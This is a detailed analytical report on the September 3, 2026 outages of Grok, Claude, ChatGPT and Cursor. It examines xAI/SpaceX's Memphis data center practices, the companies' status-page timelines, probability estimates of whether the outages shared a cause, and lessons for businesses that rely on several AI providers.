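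The way xAI built the sites contributed to this. It had thousands of contractors install cooling pipes, electrical wiring and network cables in the same area at the same time, and planned to add redundancy later. Team members could also buy equipment with little supervision, so specifications varied within the same data center. Mismatched equipment is harder to maintain because a spare part for one unit may not fit another.

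Missing backup matters more when several systems all have to work. Suppose a data center needs its power supply, pumps, chillers and network, and each is available 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, all four work at the same time about 99.6% of the time, which leaves about 173 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If each has a full spare that also fails independently, the expected downtime falls to about 10 seconds. The real figure is higher because a single cause can disable both a system and its spare, but even imperfect backup prevents many outages.

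The sources are anonymous, and some may be former employees with a grievance about the reorganization. But their claims are specific and fit the cracked turbines, the rented chillers and SpaceX's decision to replace the people in charge. The timing is less certain, because "months" without backup could mean that SpaceX had fixed the problem at one site but not another by September. Owen's summary describes gas units and batteries as backup at Colossus, which suggests that at least part of the Memphis operation had some, but it is unclear whether the building that failed did.

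### New managers in the summer of 2026

SpaceX had begun to change the team before the outage. In late June, Wesley Salandro replaced Dan Rowland as its head, according to Yang. Salandro had worked at SpaceX for more than seven years and had been vice president of production for the Falcon rockets and Dragon spacecraft. Rowland, who had worked on Tesla's Dojo supercomputer before joining xAI, left soon afterward.

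Jake Palmer, who ran physical infrastructure, left in late July, according to Shopifreaks. He had held that role since an April reorganization, according to 1001rss' *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*. Logan McConnell joined the infrastructure team from Starbase, SpaceX's launch site in Texas. The managers responsible for purchasing and finance also left, and one project engineer moved to OpenAI in August. Another team member, who had helped design the data centers, now works on infrastructure at Anthropic.

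To fill the gaps, SpaceX asked its rocket and Starlink engineers to volunteer for six to eight weeks at the data centers. More than 1,300 signed up, and over 300 had joined by about September 9, Yang reports. Civil engineers from Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, also moved to the project, according to an anonymous Daily News summary, *Elon Musk Replaces Executives Over SpaceX AI Data Center Reliability Issues*. The new managers reduced employees' freedom to buy equipment and make decisions on site. SpaceX also postponed the start of construction at data centers outside Memphis, including in Texas, and the new team began planning more backup and testing.

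By the day of the outage, Salandro had been in charge for a little over two months, which was enough time to identify missing equipment but probably not to order, install and test backup systems for sites of this size. The changeover could also have added some risk, because many people who knew the original wiring and piping had left, and their replacements were redesigning parts of data centers that customers were using. If construction work did damage a power line, as Yang claims, it could plausibly have happened during this kind of work.

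### Speed against reliability

xAI had strong reasons to build quickly. Its 122-day construction of Colossus 1 impressed Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who called it superhuman, and let a company founded in 2023 train on one of the world's largest clusters a year later. SpaceX had about 1.4 gigawatts in operation by June 2026, according to Daily News. In the summer of 2025 Colossus 1 was the only site running, with about 340 megawatts by Epoch AI's estimate, so capacity had roughly quadrupled in a year. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, wrote that SpaceX may be the fastest data center builder in the world.

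Building quickly is also worth a lot of money. Gaffney reports an estimate from the energy-data firm Cleanview that AI data centers can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, opening a 100-megawatt site in 122 days instead of two years (608 days earlier) would be worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion. xAI did not rent out Colossus 1 in its first year and a half, so for most of that time the benefit was a better Grok, which is harder to value in dollars.

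Compared with this head start, the time lost directly to outages looks small. A site with 99% availability instead of 99.9% loses an extra 3.3 days a year, which would take about 185 years to add up to 608 days. A person involved in financing AI data centers told Malik that some are up only about 80% of the time. Even at that rate, losing 608 days would take more than eight years, by which time most of the GPUs would be obsolete.

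But this comparison is too generous to xAI, which could have installed more backup and tested it for, say, an extra month instead of choosing between 122 days and two years. If that raised availability from 95% to 99.9%, it would prevent about 18 days of downtime a year and make up for the month's delay in 20 months. If availability was already 99%, making up for the delay would take nine years. Whether xAI was right to skip the backup therefore depends on how often the sites failed, which SpaceX has not published.

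Other companies have faced similar problems. The developer Crusoe built the first two buildings of a data center for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, in about a year, with thousands of people working around the clock. In its first winter, the site went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. The energy company Joulent took a more cautious approach at a planned 2.67-gigawatt campus in West Texas, where Microsoft requires 99.999% reliability, or about five minutes of downtime a year. Joulent's chief executive told Malik that the extra engineering had delayed the first power delivery from 2027 to 2028.

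Backup systems also became more important when SpaceX began renting out computing power. In 2024 xAI used Colossus 1 mainly for its own work, and if the power failed, its researchers waited and then restarted their training. By the summer of 2026 Anthropic was using the Memphis sites to serve paying customers, and SpaceX could lose its largest tenant if the power failed repeatedly.

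## September 3, 2026: which services failed and for how long

Claude began returning errors at about 6:23 a.m. Pacific time on Thursday, September 3. Grok went down at about 6:30, which was 8:30 in Memphis, and ChatGPT followed at 7:43. All three were working again by 10:07. The times below come mainly from the companies' status pages and statements. UTC times, which are seven hours ahead, are in parentheses.

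| Service | Start | End | Duration | Company's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 a.m. (13:23) | 9:16 a.m. (16:16) | 2 hours 53 minutes | "Infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 6:30 a.m. (13:30) | 10:07 a.m. (17:07) | 3 hours 37 minutes | Outage at the Memphis compute center |
| Claude and other Anthropic models in Cursor | 7:17 a.m. (14:17) | 9:31 a.m. (16:31) | 2 hours 14 minutes | A problem at Anthropic |
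| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 a.m. (14:43) | Fix at 8:17 a.m. (15:17), incident closed at 9:55 a.m. (16:55) | 34 minutes to 2 hours 12 minutes | Routing error |
| Gemini | None confirmed | None confirmed | Unknown | Google reported no outage |

Status pages are imprecise about timing. Employees often write the entries by hand after they notice a problem, and they can correct the times later, so a gap of a few minutes between two services' reported start times does not prove which failed first.

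### Grok

During the outage, SpaceXAI's *Service Status* page listed eight of the company's 13 services as down. These were the Grok website, the iPhone and Android apps, Grok in X, the coding tool Grok Build, the plug-ins for office software, and the two APIs for the eastern and western United States. Other companies' software uses an API to send requests to a model, so products without the Grok name could have failed too.

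Five services still appeared as available: the European API, the single sign-on system for logging in, the console where developers manage their API accounts, the documentation and the company website. All but the European API can run without GPUs.

Cloud companies usually divide their services into regions so that one can keep working when another fails. SpaceXAI's two US regions, us-east-1 and us-west-2, share their names with Amazon's cloud regions in Virginia and Oregon, but both stopped when a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, failed. Both regions probably relied on the same GPUs in Memphis, though SpaceXAI has not confirmed this. Servers in each region would have forwarded requests to those GPUs, so switching regions would not have helped developers.

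It is also possible that the western region had some GPUs of its own, but too few to handle the extra requests when Memphis failed. Or SpaceXAI's staff may have marked every US service as down without checking each one.

The European API presumably used GPUs elsewhere. The status page listed it as "available," but that means only that SpaceXAI had declared no incident there. A separate section of the page reports automatic measurements, which can show a problem "even if no incidents have been declared." If the European region did keep working, it probably had too little spare capacity to serve Grok's American users as well. For example, a region that normally uses half its capacity to handle 10% of all requests can take on only another 10%.

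Published figures for the length of the outage differ slightly. WIRED reported that SpaceXAI posted its first notice at 6:30 and marked the incident complete at 10:05, a span of three hours and 35 minutes. eWeek's figure of three hours and 37 minutes puts the end at 10:07. SpaceXAI kept a separate incident record for each of the eight services, so it may have closed them a couple of minutes apart. Other reports rounded the length to "three and a half hours."

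SpaceXAI told users little while they waited. In its first message it promised to restore service "as quickly as possible," and in its last it said that "traffic is healthy again." At 8:49, more than two hours into the outage, Grok's page still showed no sign of recovery, Schoon reported in *It's not just you; ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down*. Restarting a large GPU site can easily take three hours, but SpaceXAI did not say how much of the outage was spent finding the fault, how much repairing it and how much restarting the computers.

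### Claude

Claude's recovery is easier to follow because Anthropic posted seven updates in about three hours. The monitoring company Pulsetic keeps a copy of them, *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), which shows that Anthropic first reported a problem at 6:26, with Claude Mythos 5.1, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. By 6:41 it had identified the cause and was working on a fix. At 6:50 it added four older models: Mythos 5, Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6.

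All of these except Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 had returned to normal error rates by 8:25. Anthropic announced a fix at 9:06 and closed the incident at 9:23, saying the errors had ended at 9:16.

News reports give different start times for the outage. WIRED and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* give 6:23, Engadget gives about 6:30, and others give 6:40. The earliest time is probably the most accurate, because Anthropic had already posted a notice by 6:26. The 6:30 time looks rounded, and 6:40 may come from the update at 6:41.

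CircleID calls Grok the earliest confirmed failure, but the times in its article show Claude failing seven minutes earlier. The true order is uncertain because SpaceXAI's start time for the Grok outage is the time of its first notice, and Grok could have failed several minutes before that.

The errors affected Claude's website, its API, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Anthropic's list of affected models did not include Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, although WIRED noticed that it seemed to have similar trouble briefly after 9:00. Some users could probably have kept working for most of the morning by switching to Sonnet.

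Anthropic did not publish the share of requests that failed. If 10% of requests fail, a person chatting with Claude may only have to resend a message now and then. An agent is more vulnerable because it sends many requests in a row. A task that takes 20 requests has only about a 12% chance of finishing, unless the software retries failed requests.

CircleID reported that an Anthropic spokesperson called the cause an "infrastructure issue" and did not name an outside provider. That could mean a failed data center, a network fault or a problem in Anthropic's own software, so it is unclear whether the cause was connected to Memphis. Anthropic declined to comment to WIRED.

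### ChatGPT and Codex

OpenAI spokesperson Kathleen Chaykowski told WIRED that a routing error starting around 7:43 made ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex unavailable to some users. OpenAI had a fix in place by about 8:17, about 34 minutes later.

People trying to open chatgpt.com saw 404 ("page not found") errors, and many could not log in, according to an AI-generated summary in IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's incident record. The record also lists problems with voice mode, image generation, search and file uploads. The website and login do not need GPUs, so their failures fit OpenAI's explanation of a routing error.

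Xinhua reported that OpenAI's status page later recorded a second period of errors. Pulsetic's early copy of the record, *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), shows OpenAI starting its investigation at 7:58, applying a fix by 8:50 and closing the incident at 9:55. These times more likely describe the first failure than a second one. IsDown's copy, from six days later, has the same title and the same wording for the first two updates, but gives their times as 7:43 and 8:17, which match Chaykowski's statement. OpenAI probably replaced the times when employees posted the updates with the times when the error began and the fix took effect.

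Some people may have had trouble even after 8:17. Gizmodo's *All the Major AI Chatbots Are Experiencing Outages Right Now* reported that OpenAI's status page still warned of "degraded performance" when its reporter checked that morning. After the incident, some people who controlled Codex remotely from a phone had to pair the phone again. OpenAI later labeled its incident page "Write-up published."

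The choice of end time also affects how long all three chatbots were failing together. eWeek calculated 93 minutes, from 7:43, when ChatGPT failed, to 9:16, when Claude recovered, which counts ChatGPT as down until at least 9:16. If ChatGPT recovered at 8:17, the overlap was 34 minutes.

### Cursor and Gemini

Cursor lets programmers choose among models from several companies, so it can fail when one of its suppliers does. At 7:17 it blamed "an upstream Anthropic issue" for errors with Fable 5.1, Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6. Pingoru's *Elevated errors for Anthropic Models* (2026), a copy of Cursor's record, shows that the errors affected its code editor, command-line tool, cloud agents and automations. Some agents stopped partway through a task. Cursor posted this notice 51 minutes after Anthropic's first one, so its customers probably saw errors for much longer than the official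 two hours and 14 minutes.

Schoon reported that Cursor blamed Grok's outage as well as Claude's. The notice that Pingoru copied mentions only Anthropic, but Cursor may have posted a separate one about Grok. Cursor also rented GPUs in Memphis, and neither account mentions a problem there. If Cursor was using those GPUs to train models, its customers would not have noticed an interruption.

It is uncertain whether Google's Gemini had an outage. Users reported failed and slow responses that morning, and some news outlets described an outage of all four major chatbots. Google had not confirmed a problem as of 8:36, according to *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026). WIRED reported that Google's status dashboard recorded no incident, and CircleID found none in Google Cloud's service history.

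Gemini may have slowed down because people switched to it when their usual chatbot failed. Some users may also have reported Gemini by mistake, for example because they used an app that offers several models and didn't know which one had failed. Gizmodo found no reports of trouble at Perplexity, an AI search service.

### What user reports measure

Much of the early news coverage relied on Downdetector, a website where users report service problems. Reports for ChatGPT peaked at about 38,000. ChatGPT's outage was shorter than Grok's, and OpenAI said only some users lost access, so the number of reports does not show that ChatGPT's failure was the worst of the morning.

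The number of reports depends on how many people use a service, what share of them have a problem, and how many of those report it. Suppose one in 1,000 people with a problem files a report. A chatbot with 500 million users that fails for 10% of them would get 50,000 reports, while one with 20 million users that fails for everyone would get 20,000. Judged by reports alone, the complete failure would look less than half as serious. Time of day matters too, because fewer people are awake to report a fault at 3:00 a.m. ChatGPT failed at 10:43 a.m. on the East Coast, during the working day.

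Each reporting site also has its own audience. Pulsetic, which sells monitoring tools to businesses, recorded an hourly peak of 11 reports for OpenAI and 185 for Claude, about 17 times as many.

User reports are more useful for timing, because people can send them before a company posts anything. Engadget used Downdetector to put the start of ChatGPT's problems at about 7:30, roughly 13 minutes before the official start time. But Claude and Grok had already been failing for an hour by then, so a few of the early ChatGPT reports may have come from people who had heard about a general AI outage.

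### The outage as a share of a year

Grok's 217 minutes of downtime were about five times what a 99.9% availability target allows in a month, but only 41% of the roughly 526 minutes it allows in a year. SpaceXAI could therefore have missed such a target in September and still met it for the year. It would take two more outages of the same length to exceed the yearly limit.

This calculation treats Grok as completely down the whole time. If the European API kept working, customers who used it lost no service, and the figure for Grok as a whole understates their availability.

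A 99.9% uptime target allows about 43 minutes of downtime in September. Whether ChatGPT stayed within that limit depends on when its outage ended. An outage of 34 minutes would fit, but one of two hours and 12 minutes would be three times the limit. Claude's 173 minutes would be four times the limit if they all counted as downtime. But if only 20% of requests failed on average, and Anthropic counted the time in proportion, the total would be about 35 minutes, and Claude could still have met the target.

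### SpaceXAI's apology and Musk's promise

That afternoon, SpaceXAI apologized on X to Grok's users for an outage at its Memphis compute center. It wrote, "We'd also like to apologize to our impacted compute partners," and said all systems were working again.

SpaceXAI acknowledged that the failure had affected outside customers as well as its own chatbot. The plural "partners" suggests that at least two companies were affected. "Impacted" may mean that other partners were not, perhaps because they rented machines in a different building or in a part of the site that kept its power and cooling.

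SpaceXAI's apology did not promise to prevent a repeat, but Musk wrote in a separate post that the company was "taking corrective action to ensure this does not happen again," Engadget reported. He did not describe the action or set a deadline for it, so customers could not tell whether SpaceX planned to replace one faulty part, which might take days, or add backup power and cooling to whole data centers, which could take months.

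Neither post disclosed:

- what failed, or whether the problem began with the power supply, the cooling, the network or human error
- which data center it was, and how much of it stopped
- which compute partners lost capacity, and for how long
- whether any training runs lost progress
- whether the site had backup equipment, and if so, why it did not prevent the outage
- whether customers would get refunds

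SpaceX also did not respond to WIRED's questions that day. It probably told its tenants more in private, since they would have needed to know when their machines would be back online and whether to move work elsewhere.

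## The days after: did the outages share a cause?

The Memphis outage probably contributed to Claude's failure, while ChatGPT's failure was probably separate. No company has confirmed either conclusion, so outsiders have had to judge from the timing, the rental agreements and a few short statements.

### A shared cloud or network provider

WIRED noted that when several internet services fail at once, the cause is often a supplier they all use. That supplier could be a cloud provider, which rents out servers, or a content delivery network, which stores copies of websites close to their visitors and handles much of their traffic.

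The first suspected cause was Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. While all three chatbots were down, Schoon suggested in 9to5Google that the problem "might have something to do with Microsoft Azure." Users were also reporting trouble with Azure, and all three AI companies relied on it, along with other providers. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, credited 9to5Google but made a stronger claim, that a suspected Azure fault "appears to be at the heart" of the outages. It added that engineers and users were speculating about a shared group of servers, network or login system.

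Microsoft's business email service, Exchange Online, and several other Microsoft 365 services failed for users around the world that day, according to The Express Tribune's *Major AI platforms suffer outages* (2026). Some of those users may have reported an Azure outage when they could not open their email. But the email failure does not show that the Azure servers used by AI companies also failed.

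CircleID reported that Ars Technica checked the public status pages of Azure, Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare, a large content delivery network, and found no major incidents. Google Cloud reported no downtime either, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were working normally and that "any reporting that deviates from this is incorrect." Microsoft does not seem to have responded directly to the Azure theory, so the evidence from its side is a status page that showed no broad incident.

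The timing is also evidence against Azure as the shared cause. If the three companies had shared a broken component, their services should have failed at about the same time. Claude and Grok did, but ChatGPT kept working for more than an hour longer, and OpenAI had a fix in place while the other two were still failing.

A large Azure failure would also have been easy to notice. In 2025, a configuration error in Microsoft's content delivery network caused an eight-hour outage that affected Alaska Airlines, the bank NatWest and Heathrow Airport's website, according to ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained*. The reports from September 3 mention AI services and Microsoft's own products, but no airlines or banks.

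CircleID pointed out that the companies might share a supplier that does not appear on any public status page. This is possible, but SpaceXAI attributed its outage to a data center failure in Memphis, while OpenAI attributed its own to a routing error. A shared supplier would need to have caused both problems, unless one of the companies is wrong about its own systems.

### Which Memphis site failed?

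SpaceXAI has not said which of its two large Memphis sites failed. The answer below is inferred mainly from which companies were using each site.

Colossus 1 is unlikely to have failed alone. Anthropic was its only user, according to Epoch AI, so if only Colossus 1 had failed, Claude would have lost machines and Grok should have kept running.

Grok could still have depended on Colossus 1 in two ways. SpaceXAI may have kept a small number of GPUs there for Grok, since the site had about 230,000 and Anthropic's announcement mentioned "over 220,000." Both figures are rounded, however, so there may have been no GPUs left over. Or the building may have housed ordinary servers that Grok needed, such as its router. No published evidence supports either possibility.

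A failure at Colossus 2 explains more with fewer assumptions. SpaceXAI shared that site with Anthropic and other customers, so an outage there could stop Grok and affect several partners at once, which matches the apology. It would also explain why SpaceXAI could not move Grok to the other large site across town, which Anthropic was using.

A fault common to both sites would also fit the list of users. But the sites are several miles apart and had different main power supplies, with Colossus 1 on the city grid and Colossus 2 on the gas turbines in Southaven, so one damaged power line would be unlikely to stop both. A network or software fault could have stopped both if SpaceX managed them with the same system. But Anthropic would then have lost all of its roughly 325,000 GPUs in Memphis, making it harder to restore most of its models by 8:25 a.m. Pacific time, well before Grok recovered.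 SpaceXAI also wrote "center," not "centers," in its short apology, though it may not have chosen the word that carefully.

Yang reported, without naming a source, that construction work had affected a power line. This claim also fits Colossus 2 most easily, because workers could have damaged a line between the Southaven turbines and the data center without causing a power cut anywhere else in Memphis.

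The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federally owned utility that generates most of the region's electricity, was not yet a major supplier to the site. That may be why neither TVA nor the city utility seems to have said anything about a fault on September 3. Their silence is weak evidence against a fault, because utilities do not announce every fault that affects a single customer.

The time of day is also consistent with a mistake by construction crews, who would normally be at work when Grok went down, at about 8:30 on a Thursday morning in Memphis. But the technicians who install software updates and maintain cooling equipment would normally be at work then too, and their mistakes could also have stopped the site.

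### Did the Memphis outage affect Claude?

If all of Colossus 2 failed, Anthropic lost nearly half of the computing power it rented from SpaceX. It rented about 100,000 GPUs there, less than a third of its Memphis total, but they were newer and faster than most of those at Colossus 1. At two and a half H100-equivalents each, they match about 250,000 H100s, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 276,000 for the whole of Colossus 1.

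Claude also ran on machines from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the outage would not have stopped it completely. Suppose the lost GPUs made up 10% of Claude's total capacity, and Claude was using 95% of it when they failed. The remaining 90% could not serve all the requests, so about one in 19 would fail. Users and software would retry, which would add to the load and cause more failures. Grok apparently had no other large site in the United States, so the same outage would stop it almost entirely.

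An Anthropic spokesperson told Gizmodo that an infrastructure issue had caused "a partial outage," while SpaceXAI listed every US Grok service as down. Losing a data center can cause a partial outage, but so can a faulty software update that reaches only some of a company's servers.

Claude recovered 51 minutes before Grok, and most of its models were back well before that. This doesn't rule out a connection, even though the Memphis site was presumably still down. Anthropic could have moved requests to its other suppliers or taken machines away from training and research. Loading models onto those machines and gradually increasing their traffic could plausibly have taken an hour or two. SpaceX may also have restored its customers' machines before its own.

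The order of the failures is a more serious problem. Claude's official start time is seven minutes before Grok's. If the Memphis data center caused Claude's errors, it must have failed by 6:23, and SpaceXAI must have taken at least seven minutes to report the failure.

A delay of that length would not be unusual, since SpaceXAI's start time is the time of its first notice, which came only four minutes after Anthropic's. One hall may also have lost power or overheated before another, stopping Anthropic's machines first. The official times therefore do not rule out a connection, though a precise record of when Grok's requests began to fail could rule one out.

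SpaceXAI's apology to its "impacted compute partners" doesn't show that Anthropic was affected, because the plural could refer to any two of SpaceX's customers. But *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, by measuredai, describes SpaceX as renting out more than half of its Memphis computing power, and Anthropic had by far the largest share. A failure big enough to affect several customers would probably have affected Anthropic too, unless it was confined to one part of the site.

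Yang's article says SpaceX stated that the outage had knock-on effects on customers including Anthropic and Google. The apology SpaceXAI posted names neither company. SpaceX may have told a reporter more than it posted, or Yang may have added the names from the known list of customers. The article cites The Information for its account of the new management, but not for this statement. If SpaceX did make the statement, it would nearly settle whether the outages shared a cause.

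On September 9 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that publishes guidance on computer security, published a claim that the Memphis outage had brought down Claude, then withdrew it the same day. The Alliance had stated a plausible inference as an established fact, but the correction does not show that the claim was false.

Engadget reported that Anthropic had not said whether its problem was related to SpaceXAI's data center. This silence is only weak evidence against a connection. Companies usually benefit from telling customers that a supplier was at fault, as Cursor did when it publicly blamed Anthropic less than an hour after Claude began to fail. If the Memphis data center was responsible, Anthropic had a reason to say so. But its agreement with SpaceX may limit what it can disclose, and it may not have wanted to draw attention to its dependence on a competitor.

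### Users switching to other chatbots

ITPro reported that some people on X suggested a domino effect, in which Grok and Claude failed, their users moved to ChatGPT, and the extra traffic brought down ChatGPT too. This could explain only ChatGPT's later failure. Claude and Grok failed within minutes of each other while ChatGPT was still working, so users had little time to give up on one and overload the other.

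ChatGPT failed about 80 minutes after Claude, which is consistent with users switching to it and overloading it. The extra traffic could have been substantial. If Claude and Grok together normally handle a fifth as many requests as ChatGPT, and half of those requests moved to ChatGPT, its traffic would have risen by 10% on a weekday morning, when it was probably already busy. Programmers who switched from Claude Code to Codex could have each added more load than other users, because coding agents send many long requests.

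A possible precedent is the morning in June 2024 when ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all failed. ChatGPT was down from 7:33 to 10:17 Pacific time, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown*. Perplexity displayed a message about a surge in requests, as one would expect if ChatGPT's users had moved there. Claude displayed an error about its web page instead, so even then the evidence for overload was mixed.

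The "page not found" and login errors on September 3 do not look much like overload. An overloaded chatbot usually responds slowly or displays a message saying it is at capacity, as ChatGPT did in 2024.

ChatGPT's recovery is also hard to explain this way. OpenAI said it had a fix in place by about 8:17. Grok was still down then, and most of the affected Claude models did not return to normal until about 8:25, so few of the people who had switched would have gone back. If their requests had overloaded ChatGPT, its problems should have continued unless OpenAI added capacity or turned some users away.

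Extra traffic could still have contributed by exposing a weakness in OpenAI's router. A setting that works at normal load can fail when traffic rises or arrives from different places.

### How likely was a coincidence?

Large AI services fail often enough that some of their failures overlap by chance. ChatGPT's outage on September 3 was its second that week, after one on Monday, as Rigsby reported in *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Hit by Widespread AI Outages*. ChatGPT and Claude had also failed on the same day in April, according to LADbible's *ChatGPT and Claude down for users in global outage* (2026). The April failures came more than two weeks before Anthropic announced its agreement with SpaceX, so the Memphis machines cannot have caused that overlap.

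A simple formula gives the number of overlaps to expect if two services fail independently. Suppose the first has N1 incidents in T hours, each lasting d1 hours, and the second has N2 incidents, each lasting d2 hours. An incident at the second service overlaps with one at the first if it starts no more than d2 hours before the first incident begins and no later than the moment it ends, d1 hours after that. The window is therefore d1 + d2 hours long. If the second incident is equally likely to start at any time, the chance that it falls in this window is (d1 + d2) / T. There are N1 × N2 pairs of incidents, so the expected number of overlaps is:

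N1 × N2 × (d1 + d2) / T

For example, if each service has ten two-hour incidents in a 720-hour month, the expected number of overlaps is 10 × 10 × 4 / 720, or about 0.56 a month. If each has two three-hour incidents, the expected number is about 0.03 a month, or one overlap every two and a half years.

If three services each have N incidents of duration d, the expected number of times that all three are down together is 3 × N³ × d² / T². Such overlaps are much rarer than overlaps between two services. Both formulas depend heavily on the assumption that failures are spread evenly over the day and week.

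Incidents are probably not equally likely to start at any hour, because companies make most of their changes during working hours, when demand is also highest. The joint failures in June 2024, April 2026 and September 2026 were all under way on a weekday morning in the United States. If incidents started only during nine working hours on each of 22 weekdays, T would be 198 hours instead of 720. The table compares the two assumptions using example numbers of incidents, not counts from the companies' records.

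| Incidents per service per month | Length of each | Hours when they can start | Overlaps between two services | All three down together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 hours | 720 | 0.56 a month | Once in 3.6 years |
| 10 | 2 hours | 198 | 2.0 a month | Once in 3.3 months |
| 2 | 3 hours | 720 | 0.03 a month | Once in 200 years |
| 2 | 3 hours | 198 | 0.12 a month | Once in 15 years |

The answer therefore depends mostly on what counts as an incident. Status pages include many small problems that affect one feature or a few users, and these often overlap without anyone noticing. Outages serious enough to make the news are much rarer. ChatGPT's two outages in one week would amount to eight or nine a month, but one week is too short to give a reliable rate.

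The same method can test each part of the September 3 overlap separately. Claude or Grok was failing for about 3.7 hours that morning, and OpenAI put ChatGPT's outage at about 34 minutes. If ChatGPT has between two and ten such incidents a month, the chance that one of them overlaps with a given 3.7-hour period is between 1% and 6%. If they all happen in working hours, the chance is between 4% and 22%. The overlap is not unlikely enough to outweigh OpenAI's statement that it had a routing error.

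The Claude and Grok outages are different because they overlapped and also started within seven minutes of each other. An independent Claude incident would have to start within a 14-minute window to be that close to Grok's. Even if Claude had ten incidents a month, all in working hours, the chance of this would be about 1.2%. With two incidents spread over the whole month, it would be less than 0.1%.

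The probability that the outages were connected also depends on how plausible a connection was before considering their timing. Suppose someone who knew about Anthropic's machines in Memphis, but not about the timing, gave a one-in-three chance that an outage there would disrupt Claude. Suppose also that if it did, the two official start times would be within seven minutes of each other half the time. A match is then about 42 times as likely with a connection as without one (50% compared with 1.2%), which raises the probability of a connection from one in three to about 95%. If the starting probability were 10%, it would rise to about 82%.

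These percentages are probably too high. Choosing a seven-minute window after seeing the times exaggerates the match, and doubling the window halves the ratio. The calculation also leaves out Anthropic's silence and that Claude's official start time came first. Still, a coincidence between Claude and Grok would be considerably less likely than one between ChatGPT and the other two.

### What a post-mortem could settle

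It is much easier to tell whether outages share a cause when the company at fault explains what happened, as Cloudflare did after its outage on November 18, 2025. ChatGPT, Claude and X all had problems that day, along with many unrelated websites. Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack, partly because the service kept recovering and then failing again.

Cloudflare published a post-mortem the same day. It had changed the permissions on a database, which caused a query to return duplicate entries. These roughly doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare used to recognize bots. The file then exceeded a limit in the software that handled customers' traffic, and the software crashed. Service kept recovering and failing again at first because Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and only some parts of the database had received the change, so some files were good and others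 were bad.

This account was convincing because it explained details that outsiders had seen but could not understand, and because other companies could compare it with their own records. It also meant that nobody needed to calculate the odds of a coincidence.

Microsoft routinely publishes similar information. The *Azure status history* entry for a problem that began on September 30, 2026, traces slow configuration of some network gateways to an earlier software change. It gives the times when engineers identified the problem and reversed the change, and lists what Microsoft is doing to prevent a repeat.

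SpaceX and Anthropic seem to have released nothing comparable by early December. Local news in Memphis focused on electricity supply instead. On November 30, The Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid* covered the new grid connection, its large battery system and TVA's assurance that neither should affect Memphis customers' rates or power.

A few facts would answer most of the remaining questions. SpaceX could name the site that failed and say when it lost power, cooling or network access. Anthropic could say where the machines that stopped responding at 6:23 were located. If they were in Memphis and stopped at the same moment as Grok's, the two outages had a common cause. If they were in an Amazon or Google data center, the close timing was a coincidence.

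Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that unless the cause is clear, businesses cannot judge how likely the outages are to recur or how much their AI suppliers depend on the same infrastructure.

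## September 2026: advice to businesses that use more than one AI service

A business that kept Grok as its backup for Claude got almost no benefit from it on September 3, because Grok worked for only the first seven of the 173 minutes in which Claude was failing. ChatGPT was a much better backup, working for the first 80 of those minutes and, if OpenAI's fix took full effect at 8:17, for 139 in total.

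Cornelißen (2026) wrote in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* that people working with coding agents had nowhere to switch, because all three obvious choices were down at once. That was true only while ChatGPT was failing too, and it depended on how a business accessed the models. Notebookcheck counted 15 affected components of ChatGPT and four of Codex in *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, and OpenAI's incident title names only those two products. A company whose own software sent requests to OpenAI's API may therefore have had a working backup all morning.

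Businesses had good reason to want a backup. Ookla, the company behind Downdetector, counted the days on which a major AI app received more than ten times its median number of problem reports. It found six such days across four apps in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. Apps can get more reports simply because they have more users, so these figures may exaggerate the decline in reliability.

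### Competing products in the same building

The Cloud Security Alliance withdrew its claim that the Memphis outage had brought down Claude. It also argued that two competing products can rely on the same building, and that customers cannot tell this from an ordinary contract or a status page. That argument does not depend on the withdrawn claim, because Claude and Grok both used the Memphis sites in September, whatever caused Claude's failure.

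Status pages tell customers very little about suppliers. On August 28, Notebookcheck reports, Anthropic blamed problems with Claude Cowork and Claude Code on "an issue with an upstream cloud provider", a phrase that identifies neither the company nor the site. Full explanations are rare. In *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) collected more than 500 incident reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI and found that only about 6% had a post-mortem. Anthropic had published two post-mortems for 141 incidents.

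The Alliance's argument is slightly too strong in this case, because SpaceX's prospectus had named Anthropic as a tenant in Memphis months earlier. A careful customer could have worked out that Claude and Grok were poor backups for each other. But SpaceX disclosed the tenancy only because it was selling shares and the contract was very large. The disclosure also did not show which Claude models ran in Memphis or how much of Claude's traffic the site carried.

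A business can ask its AI suppliers which data centers serve its requests and how much of their capacity is in the largest one. Before the September 3 outage, truthful answers would have given customers a reason not to pair Claude with Grok. Customers could not have used those answers to predict ChatGPT's routing error or to keep any service running. The answers can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic had no machines in Memphis in April and about 325,000 GPUs there by the summer, so a contract would need to require notice of such changes.

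### How much a shared site matters

Suppose two services are each available 99.5% of the time, so each is down for 0.5% of the year, or about 44 hours. If they fail independently, both are down at the same time for 0.5% × 0.5%, or 0.0025%, of the year, which is about 13 minutes.

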